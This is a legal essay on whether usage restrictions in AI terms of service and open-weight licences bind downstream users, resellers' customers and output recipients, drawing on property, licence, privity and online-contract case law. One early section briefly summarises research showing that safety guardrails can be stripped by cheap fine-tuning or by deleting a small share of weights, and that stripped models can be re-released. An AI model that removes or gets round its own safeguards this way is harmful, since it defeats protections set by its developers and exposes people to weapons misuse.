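# Can the usage restrictions in AI terms of service bind people who never agreed to them?

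## What the terms say and whom they are meant to cover

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models publish rules about what other people may do with those models in terms of service, usage policies and licences. Many of these rules aim to prevent harm, for example by forbidding customers from designing weapons with the model or switching off its safety features. A usage restriction is a term that limits what people may do with a model or how they may change it. A usage restriction meant to prevent harm is also a safety condition.

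Usage restrictions in AI terms of service mostly take effect as contracts, if they take effect at all, and a contract normally binds only the people who made it. Property law is different, since a landowner can sue a trespasser who never agreed to stay off the land. AI models often reach people through other firms or as copies of copies, so a developer will often want to restrain a non-signatory, meaning someone who has made no contract with it, signed or otherwise.

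Developers present these terms as safeguards. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of openly released models, Meta answered in part by citing the usage policy for its Llama 2 model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientist Henderson and the Stanford law professor Lemley, recounts that exchange sceptically. They found that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms, though some had suspended accounts.

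### Models, weights and copies

A model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve, and the finished weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights more or less has the model. A separate program must carry out the calculations the weights encode, but Henderson and Lemley point out that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that program easily.

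A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Customers send inputs through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They get outputs back but not the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these releases are not fully "open source" because the developer withholds the training data and pipeline.

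Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Developers cannot take these models back once they release them. A model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face can delete its own copy, which will stop many casual users, but this does not remove copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this limit as a basic difference between open-weight and hosted models.

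Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, often for ordinary purposes such as adapting it to a minority language or to legal drafting. It also changes the weights, which a model's trained refusals of harmful requests depend on. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which less than a dollar of fine-tuning through OpenAI's own hosted service produced a version of ChatGPT with no safety guardrails. In another, researchers removed a model's guardrails by deleting three percent of its weights. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's safety training accidentally. A company that hosts a model can still filter its inputs and outputs, but someone running downloaded weights can leave the filters off.

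Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It requires no access to the teacher's weights, and researchers have produced highly capable students with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An early case was Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built by taking the weights of Meta's Llama and training them on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each company might claim that its own terms governed the material the researchers took from it.

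### Three kinds of document

Terms of service govern accounts, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one set for individuals and another for commercial customers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describes the terms as "a contract between you and Anthropic" and states that a person agrees to them by accessing the services. The terms contain some restrictions, such as a ban on using Claude to develop competing products, but most of the rules on harmful use are in a second document that the terms incorporate.

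The usage policy lists forbidden uses and sets requirements for risky ones. It is an announcement on its own and gains contractual force when a contract incorporates it. The consumer terms do this by stating that they "include our Acceptable Use Policy" (an older name for the usage policy). Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, incorporate it by allowing the customer "and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the policy.

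Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle, and co-authors examined the terms of 13 generative AI services in early 2023. *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes terms and conditions as arguably more binding than acceptable-use policies, which it calls "fuzzier" and less enforceable. Incorporating the policy into the terms removes much of that difference for an account holder, but it does not by itself bind someone who has no contract that could incorporate the policy.

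Downloadable model weights come with licences, which are permissions that make lawful an act that would otherwise infringe the licensor's right. In its Open Model License Agreement, the chip maker NVIDIA (2025) permits anyone to copy, modify, sell and redistribute certain models, on conditions. NVIDIA also drafted the document as a contract, under which anyone who uses, copies, modifies or distributes any part of the model agrees "to be bound by this Agreement". NVIDIA can therefore rely on both a permission that can end and a promise that it can try to enforce. The permission helps NVIDIA only if it owns a right that the user would otherwise infringe, and it is in doubt whether such a right exists in model weights.

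Many other open-weight licences restrict use, including Meta's Llama licences and the RAIL ("responsible AI") family, but not all do. The newer Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, has no clause on guardrails or ethics, and the permission it grants is irrevocable unless the user brings certain patent or copyright suits. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), released in August, comes under yet another licence, OpenMDW. If a developer attaches no safety condition, there is none to pass on to later users.

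### Two conditions in the developers' own words

The first relevant condition is a ban on weapons development. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using the company's products to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" and other systems designed to deliver lethal or destructive force. Separate entries cover biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's shorter *Usage policies* (2025) rule out "weapons development, procurement, or use". The cloud platform Databricks posts a copy of OpenAI's policies in its documentation, which is one way a developer's rules reach an intermediary's customers.

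The second is a ban on removing safeguards. Anthropic tells users not to "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails established within our products" without its authorisation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists "attempts to circumvent our safeguards" among the things the company's policies may prohibit.

Under NVIDIA's 2025 licence, a user's rights end automatically if they bypass, disable or weaken a safety guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A downloader may therefore replace a guardrail but may not remove it without a replacement. This wording makes the safeguard a limit on the permission itself, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have written plain prohibitions.

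These conditions can vary between customers. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers, and it runs programmes through which vetted cybersecurity and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards. Two people using the same model through different suppliers may therefore face different rules, and someone further down the chain has no obvious way to find out which rules apply.

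Not every usage restriction is a safety condition. Anthropic's policy also bans unauthorised resale and the use of outputs to train other AI models. The training ban could serve safety, since it might stop someone from reproducing a model's abilities without its safeguards. It also protects the developer from competitors, and Henderson and Lemley discuss terms of this kind as restraints on competition.

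### Who counts as a user

Anthropic published its current usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The previous version applied to anyone who "can submit inputs", including through "authorized resellers or passthrough access", according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, who compared the two texts. The new one applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services". Anthropic calls all of these people "users" and lists them:

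- individuals who use its own apps
- developers and businesses that use its API and developer platforms
- customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers
- "the end users of products or services integrating Claude"

The first two groups deal with Anthropic directly, under its terms of service. In the third group, a cloud provider's customer has a contract with the provider and may also have one with Anthropic. For example, Anthropic has drafted terms for US government bodies that order through a reseller. These terms set out duties for Anthropic and the customer, and require the customer and its users to follow the usage policy. The customer therefore has a contract with Anthropic, but it is not clear that its staff do, although the same clause names them.

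People in the fourth group may not know that Anthropic is involved. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on Claude. Anthropic requires the company to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but the notice "does not need to identify Anthropic, Claude, or the model used". A customer who types a question into the assistant is a "user" under the policy, which purports to govern what they type. Yet the customer may never have seen the policy or had any reason to look for it. Listing these people shows that Anthropic wants the policy to cover them, but it doesn't establish that they agreed to it.

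The definition is wide, but it covers only people who submit inputs. A person who reads a report that Claude drafted, or copies code that Claude wrote, has submitted nothing to Anthropic and so is not a user. The policy mentions such people mainly to protect them. For example, someone who receives medical or legal advice based on Claude's output must be told that AI helped produce it. Henderson and Lemley draw the same boundary from contract law. In their view, terms of service bind at most the parties who deal with the AI company, and do not "run with" the outputs in the way that some restrictions on land bind each new owner.

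Defining users as people who submit inputs would not suit open-weight models, because a person who runs downloaded weights at home sends the developer nothing. NVIDIA's 2025 licence defines "you" as anyone "exercising permissions granted by this Agreement". NVIDIA also requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the agreement. It claims no ownership of outputs and states that they are not derivatives of the model, so they fall outside the agreement.

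### Two chains and a bystander

Two simplified supply chains and one person outside them cover most of the situations in which the law might give different answers. In the hosted chain, a developer supplies a reseller, which supplies an app maker, which supplies an end user. In the open-weight chain, a downloader takes the weights from the developer's page, fine-tunes them and uploads the result, and a later user downloads that copy. The person outside both chains is the bystander, or output recipient, who sees only the model's output.

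| Person | What they receive | From whom | Dealings with the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reseller | Access to the hosted model | Developer | A contract |
| App maker | Access to the hosted model | Reseller | None, unless the developer insists on its own terms |
| End user | Answers inside an app | App maker | None |
| Downloader | The original weights | Developer | A download under a licence |
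| Later user | Fine-tuned weights | Downloader | None, though a copy of the licence may come with the file |
| Output recipient | Text, code or a design | Anyone who used the model | None |

The developer imposes the same two safety conditions throughout: no weapons development, and do not remove the safeguards.

Tse and colleagues describe the open-weight chain, in which a skilled team strips the safeguards from a model and re-releases it, and ordinary users who could not have done this themselves download and run the result. One removal can put an unsafe model in the hands of many people.

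Even if the two conditions bound everyone, their wording would not clearly cover everyone. A bare ban on removing safeguards covers the downloader who fine-tunes the refusals away, but not the later user, whose copy arrived with the safeguards already gone. The weapons condition covers the later user who asks the model for help with a bomb, but it fits the output recipient badly. Someone who builds a device from instructions that a stranger posted online has developed a weapon, but has not used the model to do it.

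Suppose the end user asks the app how to make an explosive, the later user asks the stripped copy the same question on a home computer, and the output recipient follows the answer. The developer wrote its conditions to prevent all of this. Of the six people in the table, only the reseller has clearly promised the developer anything, though the downloader may have. Do any of the others owe it anything?

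## Rights against one person and rights against everyone

The answer depends on what kind of right the developer has. The holder of a personal right can enforce it only against particular people, such as the other party to a contract. A property right is a right in a thing, or in an intangible asset such as a copyright, and its holder can enforce it against people in general. Lawyers often call personal rights *in personam* and property rights *in rem*.

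A cinema ticket gives a personal right. Suppose a woman buys a ticket for Friday's film, and on Thursday the owner sells the building to someone who wants to turn it into a gym. She can claim her money back from the seller, who promised her a seat, but the new owner made no such promise and can turn her away. A tenant with a lease of the flat upstairs has a property right in the land for a period of time, so the new owner normally takes the building subject to the lease and the tenant can stay. The tenant can also sue a stranger who walks into the flat, even though the two have never met.

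### What a right consists of

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He distinguished them by the other person's position. A right in his strict sense always comes with somebody else's duty. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off, and these are two descriptions of one relation. A privilege is the absence of a duty. X may walk on the land because X has no duty to keep off it, and Y has what Hohfeld called a "no-right", meaning no right that X keep off.

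One of his examples, about a shrimp salad, resembles the problem of usage restrictions. X owns the salad and promises Y never to eat it. As far as Y is concerned, X has lost the privilege of eating it, and Y can complain if X does. X made no promise to a third person, A, so A cannot complain. A promise to keep a model's safeguards in place would work the same way. The downloader who makes the promise owes a duty to the developer, but the promise does not change the position of a later user who never made one.

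Henry Smith, of Harvard Law School, explains that Hohfeld reduced the difference between property and personal rights to one between "multital" and "paucital" relations. A paucital right holds against one person or a few, and a multital right is one of many similar rights against a large and indefinite group. On this view, a landowner has a separate right against each person who might walk onto the land, rather than a single right against the world.

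Some property scholars think this leaves out something important. In *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, Newman (2017) argues that Hohfeld failed to account for how useful the distinction is in thinking about rights and in justifying them. For example, people who walk past a row of parked bicycles know to leave them alone without knowing who owns them or what the owners want. A duty that falls on everybody works best when it is about that simple, since most of the people who owe it will never read anything about it. A usage policy is more complicated. Anthropic's has different rules for different uses and changed in November 2026, and nobody could work out what it says from one of Claude's answers. This is a reason for courts to be slow to let a private document bind strangers, though it doesn't prove that such a policy cannot.

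### Three kinds of licence

Hohfeld also used the word "licence" strictly, to mean the facts that create a privilege, such as a landowner saying "come in", and not the privilege itself. A licence in this sense removes a duty that the licensee (the person given permission) would otherwise owe. Lawyers distinguish licences by what else comes with the permission.

A bare licence is only permission. Someone who invites a neighbour in for tea has given one, and can end it by asking the neighbour to leave. The licence need not include a promise not to interfere. In another version of the salad example, the owners tell X to eat the salad if he can, but do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. X wrongs nobody if he manages to eat it, but he cannot complain if one of the owners keeps hold of the dish.

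A contractual licence is permission that someone grants as part of a contract, as a cinema does when it sells a ticket. If the cinema ends the permission early, the customer may have a claim against it for breach of contract.

The remaining kind, a licence coupled with an interest, accompanies a property right in something else. Oxford University Press' *Licenses*, an exercise for law students, gives the example of a right to take timber from another person's land. The holder has to enter the land to get the timber, and the landowner cannot defeat that right by withdrawing permission to enter.

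AI terms are mostly contractual licences. A customer of a hosted model pays for permission to use it, and NVIDIA's 2025 licence combines permission with promises. A later user who receives a copy of the weights without agreeing to any terms would have at most a bare licence from the developer. Neither the customer nor the later user ordinarily acquires a property right in the model that the permission could accompany.

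### A licence gives the licensee no property

The classic statement of this rule comes from *Thomas v Sorrell* (1673), in which Thomas complained that Sorrell had sold wine without the licence that a statute required. Sorrell was a freeman of the Vintners' Company, the London wine merchants' guild. After the jury made its findings, the judges had to decide whether a patent from King James I was valid and whether a king could excuse people from the statute at all.

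To deal with that, Chief Justice Vaughan explained that such an excuse, a dispensation or licence, "properly passeth no interest, nor alters or transfers property in anything". It only makes lawful something that would otherwise be unlawful. Permission to hunt in another man's park, for example, makes the hunting lawful but transfers no property. If the owner also lets the hunter carry off the deer, the hunter acquires property in the deer, but Vaughan treated that part of the permission as a grant. He said the same about permission to cut down a tree and take it away. The concept of a licence coupled with an interest developed from these examples.

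*Thomas v Sorrell* was not a dispute about a later owner of land, so Vaughan's words are more a definition than a ruling on who is bound. American judges have used much the same definition. Hohfeld quotes one, in *Clifford v O'Neill*, who described a licence as permission to do what would otherwise be a trespass.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, applied the rule to a new occupier in *King v David Allen and Sons* (1916). King owned a site for a cinema and, before it was built, agreed to let David Allen, an advertising company, put posters on its side wall for four years. Case Judgments' *King v David Allen & Sons Billposting Ltd* recounts that he later leased the property to a cinema company under a lease that did not mention the posters. The cinema company would not allow them, and David Allen sued King.

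King lost. CaseMine's *Billposting Agreements as Personal Licenses* reports that the Lords unanimously treated the agreement as a personal licence, not as a tenancy or any other interest in land. The cinema company therefore had no obligation to honour it. The advertisers' remedy was against King, who had promised them the wall and then made himself unable to keep the promise. A later judgment that vLex excerpts cites the case for the rule that a licence could not bind a successor, even one who had notice of it.

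In 1951 the Court of Appeal seemed to take a different view in *Errington v Errington*. Legum's *Errington v. Errington Woods* gives the facts. A father bought a house in 1936 for his son and daughter-in-law to live in, paying £250 himself and borrowing £500. He kept the house in his name but promised it would be theirs once they had paid off the loan at 15 shillings a week. He died before they had finished and left the house to his widow. The son moved out, the daughter-in-law went on paying, and the widow sued to evict her.

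The court refused. In *Errington v Errington and Woods*, Lord Justice Denning decided that the couple were licensees and not tenants, because someone who has a home to themselves is still a licensee if the parties intended only a "personal privilege". But he also held that the father's promise bound the widow and anyone else who took the house from him, except a buyer who had no notice of it. A right that survives a change of owner in this way looks very like a property right. A law journal comment, *A New Equitable Interest In Land*, interpreted the decision as creating one.

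The daughter-in-law could have won on narrower grounds. The widow had inherited the house from the father, who had made the promise, so the court did not need to say anything about buyers.

The Court of Appeal returned to the older rule in *Ashburn Anstalt v Arnold*, decided in October 1987 and reported in 1989. A business had sold its interest in premises in Kensington but kept the right to stay there rent-free until the site was ready for redevelopment. Ashburn later acquired the land and sued for possession, arguing that there could be no lease without rent. The court held that a lease does not require rent, that the business had a lease, and that the lease bound Ashburn.

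Lord Justice Fox also considered what would have happened if the business had held only a licence. He concluded that a contractual licence does not by itself bind a later owner, and that Denning's wider statement in *Errington* could not stand because it conflicted with *King*, a decision of a higher court. Oxford University Press describes this as a return to the orthodox position that contractual licences are personal rights.

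Fox's remarks about licences do not strictly bind later courts, because the court did not need them to reach its result. It had already found a lease, as a follow-up judgment in the Estates Gazette confirms. In 1992 the House of Lords overruled that finding because the arrangement had no fixed maximum length, and the Court of Appeal later disagreed with another ruling in the litigation, about land registration. Judges have nonetheless continued to follow Fox's remarks about licences. The Estates Gazette reports a later case that cited *Ashburn*, about five poster panels that the Greater London Council had licensed for £400 a year. The poster company could not keep them on the land, which had become the plaintiffs'.

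A buyer can still become bound by agreeing to respect a licence, perhaps in return for a lower price. A court may then impose a constructive trust, a duty attached to property when it would be unconscionable for the owner to go back on an undertaking. According to guidance from Oxford University Press, this duty arises from what the buyer did when acquiring the land, not from the original licence. In *IDC Group Ltd and others v Clark and others* (1991), the judge required "very special circumstances" showing that the new owner had taken on a new liability. The Court of Appeal applied *Ashburn* in *Lloyd and others v Dugdale and Another* (2001) and warned against inferring such undertakings from "slender materials".

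### A contract stops at its parties

Privity is the rule that a contract can impose duties only on its parties. English lawyers usually begin with a case about the rule's other half, which limits who can claim a contract's benefits. In *Tweddle v Atkinson* (1861), the fathers of a newly married couple agreed in writing to give money to the groom, William Tweddle. The bride's father, William Guy, would pay £200, and the groom's father would pay £100. They wrote that the groom had "full power to sue" for the money. Guy died without paying, and the groom sued Guy's executor.

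He lost because he had given nothing in exchange for Guy's promise. English courts generally enforce a promise only for someone who has given something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Mr Justice Wightman held that a stranger to the consideration could not take advantage of a contract, even one made for his benefit. Mr Justice Crompton added that it would be a "monstrous proposition" to treat someone as a party for the purpose of suing but not for the purpose of being sued.

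*Tweddle v Atkinson, Executor of Guy, Deceased*, a modern digest of the case, states that an outsider to a contract can neither acquire rights under it nor become liable under it. The rule against liability is the part that matters to the end user and the later user, and it has held up much better than the rule against acquiring rights. Parliament relaxed the latter in 1999, and American courts have long let some outsiders sue. Neither change allows two people to impose a duty on a third just by agreeing that the third person has one.

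*Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre Co Ltd v Selfridge & Co Ltd* (1915), another House of Lords decision, involved a supply chain much like the hosted one. Dunlop made tyres and sold them to a dealer, Dew, which promised not to resell them below Dunlop's list prices. Dew could give other traders a discount only if they first undertook in writing to keep to the list prices too. Selfridge, a department store, supplied a tyre to a Captain Jameson at 7½ percent below the list price. It signed the undertaking a few days later but dated it the day before the delivery. The undertaking also required Selfridge to pay Dunlop a penalty for each breach. Dunlop sued, and Selfridge did not press the point that it had signed late.

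The Lords dismissed the claim. Lord Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, said that only a party to a contract can sue on it, and Selfridge had made its contract with Dew. To get round this rule, Dunlop argued that Dew had acted as its agent. Lord Dunedin was willing to accept that, but he held that the claim still failed because Dunlop had given Selfridge nothing in return for the undertaking. He disliked the result, since it let Selfridge "snap his fingers at a bargain deliberately made". He also thought that a better-drafted set of contracts could have bound a firm in Selfridge's position, and AI developers can try to draft such contracts.

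Selfridge had signed a document in Dunlop's own form, probably knowing why Dew wanted the signature, and still owed Dunlop nothing under the contract. Most people who use AI models through somebody else's product have a stronger case for not being bound. The customer using the travel company's booking assistant, for example, has signed nothing and may never have heard of Anthropic.

### The argument and what it leaves out

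The argument that usage restrictions do not reach non-signatories can now be set out in full:

1. A usage restriction is a term of a licence or a contract.
2. A licence creates no property interest.
3. A contract burdens only its parties.
4. Downstream users (people who get a model, or access to it, from someone other than the developer) are not parties.
5. So the restriction does not bind them.

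The land cases support the second premise, and *Tweddle* and *Dunlop* support the third. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true.

Suppose that, before King leased out his cinema, a stranger had pasted a poster on its wall without a contract with King or a licence from him. King could have taken the poster down and sued for trespass because he owned the wall, even though the stranger had never agreed to keep off it. The absence of a contract is a defence to a claim for breach of contract, but not to a claim for trespass. It often makes the stranger's position worse, since a contract might have included permission.

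The second premise is true, but it concerns what a licensee receives, not what the licensor owns. In *King*, the advertisers had permission to use a wall and wanted that permission to survive a change of occupier. A developer that wants to enforce a usage restriction is more like the wall's owner, who has let some people use it on certain terms and wants to keep everyone else off. *Thomas v Sorrell*, *King* and *Ashburn* do not weaken an owner's rights against strangers.

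Permission from a licensee would not help the stranger either. In Maitland Chambers' *London Development Agency v Mehmet Nidai* (2009), a landowner argued that a company with only a licence could not grant leases of two shops, because it could not give others more than it had itself. If a developer owned the relevant rights in its weights, it could make the same argument about a downloader who had permission to use them with the safeguards on and passed them to someone else with the safeguards off.

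Hohfeld's salad example avoids this difficulty because X owns the salad. If Y owned it, X and A would both need Y's permission to eat any of it.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that the developer has no exclusive right in what the downstream user uses, meaning no right to stop others from using or copying it without permission. If so, the developer cannot enforce the restriction as a promise, because the downstream user made none, or as a limit on a permission, because the user does not need the developer's permission.

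The missing premise was true in *Dunlop*, and two of the judges relied on it. Lord Dunedin pointed out that Dew owned the tyres and could give good title to anyone it liked. If Dew broke its promises, Dunlop could sue it for damages, but the breach would not affect the buyer's title. Dunlop's lawyers had argued that Dew's right to resell was a permission from Dunlop. Lord Parker rejected this because Dew was free to resell the tyres on any terms, except where it had promised otherwise. Dunlop had called for a written undertaking at each step, but it had kept no ownership of the tyres.

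Henderson and Lemley ask essentially the same question about AI, namely whether you can control what someone does with a thing they got from you but that you do not own. They observe that people who think in terms of land tend to say yes, often because they assume that the supplier must have owned it. People who think about information are more likely to say no. Henderson and Lemley point out that it would be odd for a dictionary publisher to forbid readers to use a word in ways it disliked, since the publisher does not own the word. In their view, the legal answer is "it's complicated". But they think that AI companies probably own rights in neither their models nor the outputs. If they are right, much of what downstream users receive does not belong to the supplier.

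The second premise is secure, at least for licences over land. The third is secure as a rule about promises, but a developer might get round it if the law allows a restriction to attach to a thing and bind each later owner. The fourth depends on the facts about each person in the chain, and it will sometimes be false, because an end user may have clicked to accept terms and then forgotten them.

The first premise is less certain than it looks. Denning remarked in *Errington* that parties cannot turn a tenancy into a licence just by calling it one. Likewise, naming a file LICENSE in a folder of model weights does not make it a licence. If the developer has no right that the user would otherwise infringe, the file can be at most a contract. A legislature could also make the premise false by turning a private restriction into a public rule.

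The missing premise has to be tested separately for each thing a person might use. The end user of a hosted model sends requests to physical computers, which certainly belong to somebody. The later user in the open-weight chain has a copy of some numbers on their own machine, so the developer would need an intangible right, such as copyright, to object. The output recipient has only text or code. This is the hardest case for a developer, especially one that disclaims ownership of outputs, as NVIDIA does.

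Even a sound version of the argument would show only that the developer's restriction does not bind these people, not that what they do is lawful. An end user who builds a bomb commits a crime whether or not they agreed to a usage policy, and someone who persuades a customer to break a contract with the developer may commit a wrong of their own.

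## Who has agreed to the terms

The argument's fourth premise, that downstream users are not parties to the developer's contract, depends on what each user did. A person can make a contract without signing or reading anything. Courts judge agreement by how someone's conduct would look to the other side, so a user who clicks "I agree" while privately rejecting the terms has still agreed. The law firm Cripps explains in *Artificial acceptance* that, similarly, under English law a website's terms can bind people who never read them, as long as the site gave them a fair chance to see the terms first.

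### Clicking, notice and conduct

American courts classify online agreements by how much the user has to do to accept them. In a clickwrap agreement, the user must click "I agree" or tick a box to continue. Courts "routinely" enforce these, according to *Ortiz v. University Credit Union*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In a browsewrap agreement, the terms are behind a link, often at the bottom of the page, and treat use of the site as acceptance. "By using this model, you agree" is a browsewrap clause. A sign-in wrap agreement falls between the two. The user clicks a button for another purpose, such as creating an account, and a notice beside it warns that clicking also accepts the terms.

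Under California law, which governs many of these disputes, a company must show either that the user actually knew of the terms and kept using the service, or that it gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the user then did something that unambiguously signalled agreement.

Much of this test goes back to the Second Circuit's decision in *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp.* (2002). Netscape offered a free program called SmartDownload on a page with a "Download" button. The only mention of licence terms was below the button, where users would see it only if they scrolled down. Several users who downloaded the program later sued over privacy, and Netscape argued that they had accepted an arbitration clause. The court held that they had not, because clicking a download button does not show agreement to terms when nothing tells the user that it will. The same users had also had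 to click "Yes" to a separate licence to install Netscape's browser, and they accepted that this licence bound them.

A visible link to the terms is not enough either. In 2011 Kevin Nguyen ordered two tablets from Barnes & Noble, which cancelled the order. Every page of the checkout had an underlined "Terms of Use" link, in some places just below the button he had to press. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that he had not agreed to the terms, because the site never told him that buying meant accepting them. The court added that the result might have been different if he had known of the terms. It also cited earlier work by Lemley, which found that courts were willing to enforce browsewrap terms against companies but not against individuals.

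Courts have recently looked closely at page design. The alarm company SimpliSafe put its notice in small grey type, and a wide white space separated it from a "Place order" button with lettering about twice as large. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* that this formed no contract. A later form failed partly because it told customers they would agree "by submitting this number", while the button was labelled only "Next". Other courts apply similar tests with mixed results. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) reports that a divided Eleventh Circuit released one consumer from terms behind an inconspicuous link, while the Sixth Circuit held another to the terms of the lender Rocket Mortgage.

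Most of these cases concern arbitration clauses, which companies use to keep customers' claims out of court. They are still a good guide to usage restrictions, because courts apply the ordinary rules on forming contracts to decide whether someone agreed to arbitrate. But several of the 2026 rulings are unpublished and do not bind later courts.

### Chatbots without an account

Some chatbots answer questions from people who have not logged in. The closest decision on such visitors is the Northern District of California's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). Bright Data collects data from websites automatically (scraping) and sells it. It had Facebook and Instagram accounts for advertising, but it scraped only pages that anyone could see while logged out. Meta told Bright Data that the scraping broke Meta's terms. Bright Data closed its accounts, wrote that it rejected the terms,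 and kept scraping.

The judge ruled for Bright Data. Meta's terms governed "your use" of its services, which he read as covering only what account holders do while logged in. Visitors without accounts never saw the terms and were never asked to accept them. Facebook's 2009 terms had covered anyone "accessing or using" the site, "whether or not you are a registered member", but Meta had since removed those words. The judge resolved the remaining doubt against Meta because Meta had written the contract.

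This is a trial court's reading of one company's terms. McCarthy observes in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* that scrapers who knew a site's terms and broke them had historically lost, whether or not they were logged in, and asks whether Meta could redraft its terms. Anthropic's policy already avoids the drafting problem, since "anyone who submits inputs" plainly includes a person without an account. But wider wording doesn't help if that person never had notice of the terms.

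A 2026 case about Grok, xAI's chatbot, suggests that logging in also affects whether users have notice of the terms. A user named Skaggs sued xAI in California, and the company tried to move the case to Texas under a clause in its terms. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's view that Skaggs had some reason to expect terms because he opened an account when he did not need one and then used Grok repeatedly. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* reports that xAI still lost because of the design of its screens.

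Someone who asks a chatbot one question without logging in has less reason to expect a contract. A clear notice beside the text box, such as "By sending a message, you agree to our terms", would probably be enough, but a link in the footer probably would not. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* finds that most websites still rely on a footer link, because stricter ways of getting agreement inconvenience users.

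### Agreement through somebody else

The customer using the travel company's booking assistant has had no notice from Anthropic. Anthropic would have to argue that the travel company agreed on the customer's behalf.

The educational software company IXL made a similar argument in the Ninth Circuit case *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* (2026). Three mothers sued IXL for collecting data about them and their children, who used its software at school. The school districts had accepted IXL's terms, in which a school declared that it had authority to consent for parents. The court held that this did not make the schools the parents' agents. A supposed agent cannot prove its authority by its own statement, and the declaration covered only data collection. Similarly, a travel company cannot bind its customers just by assuring Anthropic that it has the authority to do so.

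IXL did better with a second argument. Under a California statute, a person who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a transaction is treated as consenting to its obligations, so far as they know or ought to know of them. The mothers' complaint discussed the terms and indicated that the children still used the software. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether each mother had ratified the terms, meaning approved them afterward. A travel customer who learns of Anthropic's policy and keeps using the assistant might face the same argument, though it is unclear how much the customer would have to know.

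Sometimes one person has authority to agree for another. The National Law Review's *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026) reports that a California federal court held six children to an arbitration clause because their parents had accepted the streaming company Roku's terms. Parents ordinarily manage their children's affairs, but a travel company has no such role for its customers.

Employees often have authority to agree for their employer. If a manager opens a Claude account for a company and accepts the terms, the company is the party. LCW warns organisations in *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* that this can happen even if their representative never reads the terms. Under ordinary agency rules, someone who contracts openly for an employer does not personally become a party. A colleague who later logs in to the same account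 does not become one either. If that colleague uses the account to design a weapon, the employer may be in breach, but Anthropic has no contract claim against the colleague unless a log-in screen also asked each user to accept the terms personally.

Software can also accept terms. Suppose a researcher tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to download and test a model, and the agent clicks "accept" on the licence page. California Civil Code's *Section 1633.14* (2023) provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Massachusetts has the same rule, in *Section 14*, because both states adopted a model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users under this law. The researcher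 set the agent to work and received the model's weights, so a court would probably treat the researcher as a party to the licence.

That is less certain in England. Cripps points out that an AI system cannot legally be an agent, and asks whether its acceptance binds a user who never saw the terms. A court could answer that the program is only the user's tool, like a computer mouse. The American statute leaves a different question open, because the test for notice is what a reasonable person would have seen on the page. A program that works from the page's code may detect terms that a person would miss in pale grey type.

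### A copy without its licence

*Specht* also involved a user whose position was close to that of someone who downloads a re-uploaded model. Michael Fagan testified that he got SmartDownload from ZDNet, an unrelated site that offered free software. ZDNet's pages did not mention the licence, but they had a link to "more information" on a Netscape page, which linked to the licence. Netscape disputed his account, but the Second Circuit found that the dispute made no difference, because Netscape's own page had given too little notice to bind anyone and ZDNet's had given no more.

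Someone who downloads a re-uploaded model with the licence file missing is in Fagan's position. NVIDIA's 2025 licence provides that anyone who uses the model agrees to its terms, but people who have never seen that clause cannot get notice of the terms from it.

If the folder of weights includes the licence file, the developer has a better case, though not necessarily a good one. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a court held a buyer to licence terms that appeared on screen each time he ran the software, but a text file in a folder is much easier to miss.

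A website's owner can sometimes bind a user by sending them a letter about the terms. *Nguyen* cites a case in which a company became bound because it kept using an airline's website in breach of the terms after receiving such a letter. A person running downloaded weights at home needs nothing further from the developer, so they can ignore a letter unless the developer owns a right that makes its permission necessary.

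### When the developer changes the terms

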